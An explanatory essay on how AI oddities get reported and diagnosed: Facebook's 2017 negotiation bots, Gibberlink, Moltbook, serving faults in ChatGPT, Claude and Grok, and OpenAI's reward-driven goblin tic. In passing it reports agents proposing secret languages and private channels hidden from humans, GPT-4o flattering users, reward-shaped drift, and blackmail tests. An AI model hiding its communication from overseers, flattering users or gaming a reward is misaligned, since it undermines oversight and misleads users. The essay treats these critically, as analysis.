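Some of this wording predates the panic. FactorDaily's story says the chatbots deviated from "the scripted norms", calls them "incredibly crafty negotiators" and describes the work as a huge leap for AI. All three phrases had appeared almost word for word in The Next Web's good-humoured report of 19 June. In copying from that report, FactorDaily left out the lines about gibberish and the singularity but kept the careless phrase about norms, which reads like disobedience beside the new claim of defiance.

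By 31 July, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) had reported that, "According to a report by Fast Co Design", Facebook had "pulled the plug" on the AI, but Wilson's report for Fast Co Design had described a change of requirements rather than a shutdown.

The British newspapers followed on 31 July and 1 August. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) lists the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph, and traces all their stories to one Facebook blog post from June. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* repeats the robotics professor Kevin Warwick's remarks to the Sun, including the much-quoted phrase "this could be lethal". Warwick was talking about bots able to do something physical, "particularly military bots", whereas Alice and Bob could only divide up hats.

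"Shut down" is a defensible description if it means that Facebook ended a training run, but a misleading one if it means that Facebook ended the project. There is no evidence of the reported panic. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that when the agents stopped using English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. When BOOM asked Wilson whether Facebook had shut the program down, he answered that reprogramming it probably did mean shutting it down for a moment, but that this was "a point where literalism is difficult".

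### The corrections, and their own mistakes

Gizmodo published one of the first full rebuttals on 31 July. In *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, McKay (2017) used the Fast Company interview and Facebook's announcement to explain that the researchers had ended the garbled conversations because they wanted legible ones. Snopes obtained its statement from Lewis. The BBC reported on 1 August that the system was shut down "because it was doing something the team wasn't interested in studying". Citi 97.3 FM, a Ghanaian radio station, reprinted the BBC article as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). The Washington radio station WTOP gave a similar account in *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017).

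The Independent corrected its story of 31 July, which had opened with the words "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences", as an excerpt posted that day on the website Robohub shows (Kirkpatrick, 2017, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*). The amended version, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (The Independent, 2017), begins "Facebook abandoned an experiment". Its body says that the researchers had neither panicked nor feared the results, and a note at the end explains the change. The headline kept "shut down", so people who saw only the headline in a social media feed would have missed the correction.

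TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* relied on the Independent. Its text gave the right reason, that Facebook wanted programs that could speak to people, but its headline still announced a shutdown. The article also said that the linguist Mark Liberman thought the chatbots' system counted as a successful language if it was understood. Liberman had doubted that the system resembled a human language, and the article supported its claim by quoting remarks about vernaculars and sign languages that he had made while leading up to those doubts.

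Batra answered the coverage in a Facebook post dated 31 July, which The Logical Indian reproduced in *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017). He called the articles "clickbaity and irresponsible" and wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. If it were, he argued, every researcher who had ever killed a job on a machine would have been "shutting down AI". IANS, whose own story had helped to spread the claim, reported his complaint. Its report, published in Business Standard as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), used "malfunction" in the headline and, below Batra's objections, repeated that things had got "out of hand" and that this had "reportedly" led to the shutdown.

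The debunkers were right about the motive but often wrong about the mechanism. The Register reported a software bug that nobody else describes. The BBC said the researchers had programmed the bots to experiment with language to see how this affected their dominance in a discussion. The Logical Indian repeated this and concluded that the drift was "predicted, programmed and mundane". Lewis and colleagues had not programmed the bots to do this, and they stopped the runs in which the drift happened. eWeek wrote that the agents "received points for efficiency", but they scored only for the items they won. McKay and several others called the garble a more efficient way to trade, although nobody had measured its efficiency.

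These errors made the story falsely reassuring, because a bug can be fixed and a planned experiment is by definition under control. The actual cause was a reward that left out something its designers took for granted. Such an omission is harder to notice in advance and can recur in systems that matter more.

Many of the articles, both alarmed and sceptical, added that Google's translation software had also invented its own language, and almost nobody challenged this claim. According to the Independent, Google "was happy with that development and allowed it to continue". The BBC quoted what Google had actually said: "The network must be encoding something about the semantics of the sentence". Google was describing numbers inside one program, which represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, and the program was not using them to communicate with another machine. The claim of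 an invented language frightened nobody, so fact-checkers had little reason to look at it.

### What the corrections failed to stop

The panic story kept circulating after Gizmodo, Snopes and the BBC had rejected its central claim. A Fox News page dated 26 September, eight weeks later, carried BGR's article *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (Wehner, 2017).

The story returned on social media in the summer of 2021. *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, a fact-check by the Arabic and English verification site Misbar, describes posts with hundreds of interactions that pictured Alice and Bob as menacing humanoid robots. The story by then left out the negotiation over hats and balls and the year of the experiment, which some posts presented as new. Misbar corrected most of this but repeated the claim about Google Translate's private language.

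The scholarly article *If software is narrative* opens with the Facebook coverage and then turns to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s conversation program. It argues that ELIZA became the centre of competing narratives that went well beyond how the program worked. The same happened on a smaller scale with Facebook's chatbots, and by 2026 they had become a standard comparison for new AI scares.

### Gibberlink, 2025

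In February 2025, a video showed two voice assistants on a phone call about a hotel booking for a wedding. After each said it was an AI agent, they switched from spoken English to rapid electronic chirps. Many people who shared the video presented it as machines slipping into a secret language.

Two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration at a hackathon in London and named it Gibberlink. They instructed each agent to offer to switch from speech to chirps once it learned that the other party was also an AI. The chirps came from GGWave, an existing open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that turns text into tones, much as a dial-up modem did. The agents had invented neither the code nor the plan to use it. The tones encoded ordinary English, which the video displayed on screen, and anyone with GGWave could decode them.

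Gibberlink's agents switched from spoken English because their developers had instructed them to, so the developers got what they wanted. Facebook's agents had drifted away from English because they were not rewarded for using it. A listener could not have told the two cases apart, since people cannot follow either output. The difference is clear from the instructions, which Gibberlink's developers had published.

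### Moltbook, 2026

Moltbook was harder to judge because the instructions came from thousands of people. It opened at the end of January 2026 as a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents were supposed to post and humans to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days, screenshots circulated in which agents proposed a language that only agents could read, or private channels that humans couldn't see.

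Kahn reported in Fortune (2026) that Harlan Stewart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had looked into the most viral screenshots about private communication and linked two of them to humans. Stewart said that these people were promoting messaging apps for AI agents, and that a third screenshot showed a post that did not exist. The security company Wiz then examined a database that Moltbook had left exposed. It found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and no way to check that a post came from an AI.

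This does not mean that people faked every post. An owner could tell an agent what to write, or give it a personality and leave it alone, and readers could not tell which had happened. The Wiz figures count accounts, not the posts that people wrote or dictated. It is fair to conclude that the best-known evidence of agents seeking privacy was bad, and that the site offered no easy way to find better evidence.

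If an agent did write such a post unprompted, it may have been imitating its training data. Batra, the researcher who had answered the headlines of 2017, told Fortune that models learn from science fiction and from forums where people constantly ask to continue a conversation in private messages. He said the training data no doubt also included coverage of his own experiment, so "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. If he is right, later models learned how chatbots behave partly from the press's version of Alice and Bob.

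The viral screenshots showed posts in readable English that proposed a secret language, but they did not show agents using one or looking for another channel when someone closed the first.

### How much of this is a pattern?

The Facebook story is well documented, but it is only one case, and people remember it because the coverage went wrong. BOOM and The Logical Indian collected bad headlines about the experiment and did not count how many outlets covered it soberly or ignored it. Later cases, such as the "haunted" ChatGPT headlines of 2024 and the coverage of Anthropic's blackmail tests in 2025, also come to mind because they were striking. These examples show how a report gets distorted, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

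There is more systematic evidence on a narrower point, the use of human terms. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised a measure that hides the name of a technology in a sentence and has a language model guess which pronoun belongs there:

*Score = log(probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)*

PC Gamer's claim about growing fed up with English scores high because "he" or "she" fits well when the subject is hidden. "The researchers adjusted its parameters" scores low because the owner of the parameters is more likely to be an "it". Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to fifteen years of research papers and to news reports that cited them. Human-like framing had risen steadily in the papers, most of all in those about language models, and news headlines had more of it than the papers they reported on.

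That supports part of the complaint against the press and part of its defence, since researchers had been moving in the same direction. It does not measure exaggeration, because a headline saying that a program "learned" something can be accurate, while "Facebook AI system terminated after loss of control" is false even though it uses no human terms for the machine. Headlines also have little room and favour active verbs, which may explain some of the gap.

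The effect on readers is less clear than critics often assume. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, in either human-like or plain technical terms, and asked which products they would trust. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product, and the kind of product mattered more. Because the study tested trust in products, it leaves open whether "engineers panic" makes a newspaper reader more afraid, but it does count against the assumption that a human verb is enough to change what people believe.

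### Reasons to listen to an alarm

Some of the people who reacted strongly in 2017 had a valid point about the need to understand these systems, which the debunkings tended to leave out. Batra told Wilson that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages", and Wilson reported that Facebook admitted it had no way of truly understanding a language that had drifted. This hardly matters for a program that divides up hats. But Wayne Rash, who rejected the robot-uprising story in eWeek, argued that companies using such systems for important work would have to be able to audit them, and that "To audit the results, you need to understand what they're up to." Warwick's warning about armed machines makes a similar point, and neither argument depends on chatbots having plans of their own.

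Lewis was more reassuring than the evidence allowed. When Snopes asked him whether there was any danger in letting AI systems develop their own languages, he said no, because such systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". But a system can pursue the goal it was given and still do something nobody wanted, like the robot arm that flipped its Lego block. Lewis's own agents drifted away from English because they were pursuing the goal they had been given.

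Developers also have an interest in how the press reports these stories. Nearly every correction in 2017 relied on Batra, Lewis or a Facebook spokesperson, all of whom had reason to make the episode sound routine. Companies can also gain from making such episodes sound remarkable. Facebook's announcement had introduced the idea of an invented language, and Liberman called the chatbots' communication "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident". Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, told The Register that large corporate labs shared the blame for the hype because they promoted their breakthroughs so aggressively. At the time, Facebook was advertising for an editor to run campaigns about its AI research.

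There is good reason to believe Facebook's explanation. The paper and the announcement described the frozen partner and the reason for it in June, before anyone had accused the company of panicking, so Facebook cannot have invented the explanation in response. Lewis and colleagues had also released their code. Readers have to take much more on trust when a developer first explains a strange output after the headlines have appeared and keeps the reward and the instructions private.

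## Nonsense caused by faulty serving software: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

In February 2024, ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with nonsense for a night. OpenAI traced the trouble to a serving fault and explained it in a few sentences, which readers had to take on trust. Anthropic published a far more detailed account of a similar episode with Claude in 2025. OpenAI does not seem to have published a cause for the Arabic words that appeared in ChatGPT's English replies in spring 2026, nor does xAI for Grok's nonsense that August.

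### ChatGPT, 20 February 2024

One user asked ChatGPT "What is a computer?" and got an answer that included "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few", according to Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024). Tech.co's *ChatGPT Is Acting Weird and No One Knows Why* describes an answer to a question about jazz that repeated "Happy listening" over and over. 404 Media quoted an answer about "the pool to the land to the top of the seam". Most of the words were real, and short stretches were grammatical. A commenter on Language Log compared the answers to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which people speak fluently but make little sense.

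Headlines tended to describe the fault as madness or haunting. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* was typical, as was The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours*. Mail & Guardian's *'Haunted' ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) quoted OpenAI on the software bug in its opening paragraphs, so, as in 2017, the headline was stranger than the article. Much of the language came from users. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Goes Temporarily 'Insane' With Unexpected Outputs, Spooking Users* quotes an Ars Technica report on people who wrote that the chatbot was "having a stroke" or "going insane", though Ars Technica added that ChatGPT "does not have a mind to lose".

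Some of the coverage suggested that the output was menacing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it's being even creepier than usual* mentioned "threatening responses", and ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* quoted a phrase from a reply about programming, "let's keep the line as if AI in the room". A fault that strings words together more or less at random will sometimes produce an eerie phrase, and people are more likely to post that than ordinary nonsense.

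OpenAI at first gave no cause. When Popular Science asked for one, the company pointed to its status page (*ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*, 2024). About a day after its first public notice, OpenAI (2024) wrote that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers" because its inference kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic when a trained model runs, gave incorrect results in certain configurations of graphics chips.

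A slightly wrong number can produce a different word, since neighbouring numbers in a model's vocabulary may stand for unrelated tokens. The wrong word then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. That would explain why the answers stayed grammatical for a few words at a time while their meaning drifted. OpenAI did not discuss this, and commenters on Language Log guessed at more specific errors, such as rounding away small probabilities or dividing by the wrong quantity. OpenAI's explanation is too short to choose between them.

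If the wrong results came only from some chip configurations, the same model must have worked properly on others, which is what the first of the four tests checks for. OpenAI published no comparison that would let outsiders confirm this. The speed of the repair is some evidence for it, because a large model can't be retrained in one night, although a company could switch back to an older model that quickly. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) records that the company announced an investigation at 23:40 Greenwich time and had identified the problem seven minutes later. The length of the episode is also uncertain. OpenAI now lists ChatGPT as operating normally from 07:14 the next morning, about nine hours earlier than the time Gizmodo reported.

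### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. It sells access to Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Users began to complain about worse answers in early August 2025, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late that month. It found three separate faults that had overlapped.

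**Misrouted requests.** On 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

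The share of users who met the fault was larger. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the original rate of 0.8%, if each message went astray independently, someone would need to send only 45 messages to run that risk:

*1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30*

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. One user could therefore get a long run of poor answers while another, using the same model on the same day, saw nothing unusual. Anthropic describes these answers as degraded rather than garbled, and does not explain why servers set up for long texts handled short ones worse.

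The foreign characters had a different cause, a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. A feature meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer, and programmers could get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

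Top-p sampling normally filters out such tokens, but it does not protect against this kind of error. If a fault has already raised a Thai syllable's probability to 0.30, the syllable counts as one of the most likely tokens and passes the filter.

The compiler bug involved Google's XLA compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip. Claude computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor is built for 32-bit numbers, so XLA may convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should agree on the most probable token can then disagree.

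Rounding can cause the most probable token to be dropped, as a simplified example shows. In the 16-bit format that Claude uses, the nearest available number to 0.6000 is about 0.6016. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of exactly 0.6000, but one step records it as 0.6016. A later step, working in 32 bits, looks for tokens with a probability of at least 0.6016 and excludes that token because its probability there is still 0.6000.

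In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the software should always pick that token. Its engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the underlying precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

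Suppose the model computes the probabilities in the middle column below for the token after "The museum opens at", and the shortcut loses "nine". The other three probabilities add up to 0.40, so the software divides each by 0.40 to make the total 1 again.

| Token | Correct probability | Probability after "nine" is lost |
|---|---|---|
| nine | 0.60 | 0 |
| ten | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| noon | 0.10 | 0.25 |
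| eight | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The probability of "ten" has risen from one in four to five in eight. The most likely reply is "The museum opens at ten", which is fluent but gives the wrong hour, and nothing in it would make a reader suspect the hardware.

Losing a token does more damage the more probable that token was. Losing a token with probability *p* multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.5 in the museum example but 50 when *p* is 0.98. The next symbol in a computer program is often nearly certain. If its probability was 0.98, losing it would raise the probability of a wrong symbol from 0.01 to 0.50.

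Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller Claude model, and believes it may also have affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact method, with little loss of speed.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some answers by hand, and gives the new version to a small "canary" group of users. Anthropic says these checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would give full marks to a reply with a Thai greeting in the middle, much as the museum scorer accepted "nine nine museum nine".

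Statistical noise can also hide small faults. Consider a hypothetical test of 500 questions on which a model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those are answered wrongly, the expected score falls by about 0.6 of a percentage point. The test's standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is 1.8 points, so an engineer would be unlikely to notice the drop in a single run. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

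An evaluation can also miss a fault if it goes straight to a correctly configured server while the routing software sends users to a different one. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched their debugging tools on. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so many of the complaints were hard to investigate. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

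Comparing machines helped to settle the diagnosis. The corrupted probabilities did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. For the compiler bug, engineers isolated the shortcut in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. This result is about as clear as the first test can give, because the error arises in a sorting step after the model has made its predictions.

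The misrouting shows that the test can mislead when applied too simply. It also affected the other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. A user who got one poor answer through Amazon might have wrongly concluded that the fault occurred wherever the model ran and so lay in its weights. Comparing error rates across platforms is more informative, but measuring a rate as low as Google's takes a great many requests.

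Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, presumably in answer to users who suspected that it did. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the postmortem. But the postmortem gives unflattering details, including dates, models and failure rates, and Anthropic's engineers sent the XLA team code that reproduces the compiler bug. This gave specialists something to check, unlike OpenAI's 2024 explanation.

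### Grok's word salad, August 2026

On Wednesday 19 August 2026, users of Grok Lite, a web version of xAI's chatbot, began reporting strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a request for a PDF that returned several paragraphs, beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) reports that another user found Grok's source links led to sites about reinforcement learning research. The answers typically began sensibly and then became incoherent, as the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* reports, and the complaints had stopped by Friday. TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem.

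The only explanation came from Grok's account on X, which replied to a complaint by calling the "pure word salad" a "rare temporary generation glitch". It pointed out that xAI's status page showed no incidents and recommended starting a new chat.

Gizmodo took this as the chatbot's own output and wrote that asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning "is like asking a dog to do math". The American Bazaar presented the same words as a statement from the company. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, records that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and describes the bug as resolved. PC-Tablet's *xAI Grok Chatbot Spits Out Gibberish After Generation Glitch Hits Web Users* says, without citing a source, that the model had "misread prompt parameters".

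The confusion is understandable, because xAI publishes real statements through the same account. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, xAI posted a technical explanation there, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and xAI's staff ran experiments, including ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes), to find the wording responsible. The reply of August 2026 mentions no date, component or experiment. It reads like a chatbot's answer to a single user, and TecnoAndroid also attributes it to the bot, though nobody seems to have confirmed who or what wrote it.

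If the bot did write the reply, it is very weak evidence about the cause. A language model answers a question about its own failure as it answers any other, by producing probable words. Its input normally contains the conversation and its instructions, but not the server logs, the chip settings or the probabilities from the garbled answer. People often call broken software a temporary glitch, so the phrase is a likely reply whatever has gone wrong.

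Grok had already shown that such answers are unreliable. When X briefly suspended its account in August 2025, the chatbot gave users at least three contradictory reasons, Gizmodo (2025) reported. During the ChatGPT fault of 2024, Tech.co found a response in which ChatGPT apologised for an unclear answer but lapsed into Spanish, with the words "se siente like it drifted". Presumably the same software fault garbled both the answer and the apology.

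A chatbot's explanation can be useful if the company has connected the model to relevant information, such as a live status page. The evidence then comes from the status page, which in this case showed every service working while users were posting examples of gibberish.

The first test suggests a serving fault on Grok's website, since there were no similar reports from Grok inside X and TecnoAndroid found no sign of the problem in the mobile apps. But Grok Lite may not have been the same model as the one on X, or may have had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the serving software. TecnoAndroid reports that starting a new chat worked for most people, while The American Bazaar reports that some still got gibberish after refreshing the page. A new chat clears the garbled text from the model's input and may also reach a different server, so its success fits several explanations.

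xAI had released no technical details when TecnoAndroid wrote about the episode, and no later explanation from the company seems to have followed. Outsiders therefore do not know which component failed, how many people it affected, or whether someone fixed the fault or it merely stopped appearing. Nor can they tell whether other answers that week were wrong in ways that nobody noticed. A user who receives word salad at least knows to ignore it, whereas Claude's compiler bug could turn a right answer into a wrong one without leaving an odd character behind.

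OpenAI published a brief post-incident report in 2024 and Anthropic published a long one in 2025, but TecnoAndroid treats xAI's silence as normal and writes that AI companies don't publish such reports.

### Arabic words in ChatGPT's English answers, spring 2026

Some months before Grok's trouble, ChatGPT users reported a milder problem. From about 24 March 2026, Arabic words occasionally appeared in otherwise normal English sentences, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses*. *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*, from the Syrian news agency SANA, cites the New York Post for users' screenshots and for cases on more than one device. *Восстание машин* ("Rise of the machines"), from the Russian site Подмосковье сегодня, retells a Daily Mail story in which users also saw Armenian, Hebrew, Chinese and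 other languages. Despite its headline, the article explains that the AI is not switching languages on purpose.

Some of these words made sense in context, unlike the Thai greeting in Claude's answers. A Reddit user worked out that the Arabic word in a recipe meant "low", and guessed that the recipe called for low-fat yoghurt. AI Productivity (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote "داخل", the Arabic for "inside", instead of the English word in a program's comments. The site is minor, but it refers to a public bug report with examples that others can reproduce.

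A model trained on many languages could easily produce a foreign word with the right meaning, but a fault that raised the probability of random tokens rarely would. The Arabic word fits the meaning of a comment about looking inside a list, and is wrong only because it breaks the convention of answering in the user's language. This suggests that training caused the error, which would make it a specification error.

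This evidence is not conclusive, because a serving fault could produce the same result. If the software lost the token for "inside", which Claude's compiler bug could have caused, the Arabic word for it might be among the next most probable candidates. The examples may also be unrepresentative, since people are more likely to share a foreign word that fits the context than one that doesn't.

Unnamed specialists in SANA, and the Daily Mail as reported by Подмосковье сегодня, suggested that the model may pick a foreign token because it is more efficient or needs less computation. This is doubtful because the model computes a probability for every token anyway, so picking an Arabic one saves no computation. A foreign word could shorten a reply if it used fewer tokens, but the sampling step does not take length into account, so this would matter only if training had favoured shorter answers.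 The suggestion also does not explain why users began to notice the problem in March.

Neither article quotes OpenAI, and the company does not seem to have published a cause. It could find the cause by applying the first test or by looking at the model's probabilities directly. If the model gives "داخل" a substantial probability when everything is running correctly, it learned to produce the word in training, and reversing a software change, as Anthropic did with Claude, would not fix the problem.

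## Rewards that favoured the wrong words: ChatGPT's goblins and flattery

OpenAI never explained the Arabic words, but it did explain why ChatGPT took to calling things goblins in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that scored creature words too highly. A year earlier, the company had described how a change in rewards made GPT-4o flatter users. In both cases the servers were working and the English was fluent. The goblins were mostly a nuisance, but OpenAI linked the flattery to risks to users' mental health.

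### How OpenAI found the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can increase that much and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming.

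The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, among them "because ovens are filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that adds instructions about tone to the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rate:

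*(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.3415 ≈ 78*

The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned them once, at most one response in 78 elsewhere would have mentioned them at all. OpenAI's figures thus make it very unlikely that by March the tic was "showing up in almost every user conversation", as eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* claimed. OpenAI did not make that claim itself.

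PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

The Nerdy instructions could explain a playful tone, but OpenAI suspected that something in training was making the habit grow from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, though this figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

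### How the habit spread

If playful answers score well and some of them mention goblins, training makes both the playfulness and the word more common, as it could with the stray "i" in Facebook's negotiations. OpenAI applied its reward for playfulness only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. But when it tracked mentions of goblins during training, they had risen by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions.

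The model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy instructions, so training in one condition can affect the other. A simplified example shows why the proportions might match. A model computes probabilities from numerical scores for each token, and adding 2.3 to a rare token's score makes that token about ten times as likely. If training adds 2.3 to the score of "goblin" everywhere, its probability might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 with the Nerdy instructions, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without them. These probabilities are invented, and OpenAI does not say whether its models changed in this way.

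The word "goblin" can also appear in an answer about almost anything, so rewards on unrelated tasks can all strengthen it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined a similar effect in training on prompts built from pairs of small numbers. The correct responses to different prompts had a coherence of only 0.03, which roughly means that reinforcing one did little to strengthen the others. When the same wrong string earned reward on every prompt, reinforcing it on one prompt did more to strengthen it on the others.

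OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers often take some of these examples from a model's own output. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and the reward for playfulness raises this to 3%. If developers fine-tune the next model on a random sample of those answers, it will learn to mention goblins about 3% of the time, even if nobody rewards playfulness again.

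Imitation alone would keep the rate at 3%. It would rise further only if the developers also favoured playful answers when choosing the examples, or applied the reward again. If answers with goblins are twice as likely as others to be chosen, their share of the new training data rises to nearly 6%. If the saved examples leave out the Nerdy instructions, the next model learns to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style.

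OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but decided that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the reader needs. Identifying one therefore takes judgement, because a simple count of "frog" would include relevant uses, such as those in answers about ponds.

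OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant animals. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, it appeared twice in the prompt.

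The explanation came a day later, after people had already offered their own. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that several users thought the model was describing itself as a "goblin" instead of claiming to be a person with a soul. One user had counted more than 20 unprompted uses of the word. In at least one of them, "classic little goblin", it referred to a flaw in his code rather than to the model.

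### What the investigation leaves unexplained

Most of OpenAI's findings come from comparing things that already existed: ChatGPT before and after a launch, one personality with another, and answers with and without creature words. The scored answers were compared within the same task, so the difference in scores did not come from some tasks inviting goblins more than others. But an answer that mentions a goblin may be funnier throughout, and the reward may have favoured the humour. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with "problem" in each answer, leave the rest unchanged, and score it again.

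The check with and without the Nerdy instructions is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI could vary the instructions and watch the result. It shows that the habit was not confined to one personality, but not that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere, since another reward or the fine-tuning data could have raised both rates. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

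The equal proportions also contrast with PC Gamer's figures, which vary widely between personalities. Those figures compare two released models in everyday use, where each personality has its own instructions, so they don't contradict what OpenAI measured during training. OpenAI does not explain how the two sets of results fit together.

The drop in mentions after mid-March is also weak evidence about training. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions, so retiring the personality would remove most of those even if the model's weights stayed the same. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had moved into the weights, because it had no Nerdy setting that could explain the mentions.

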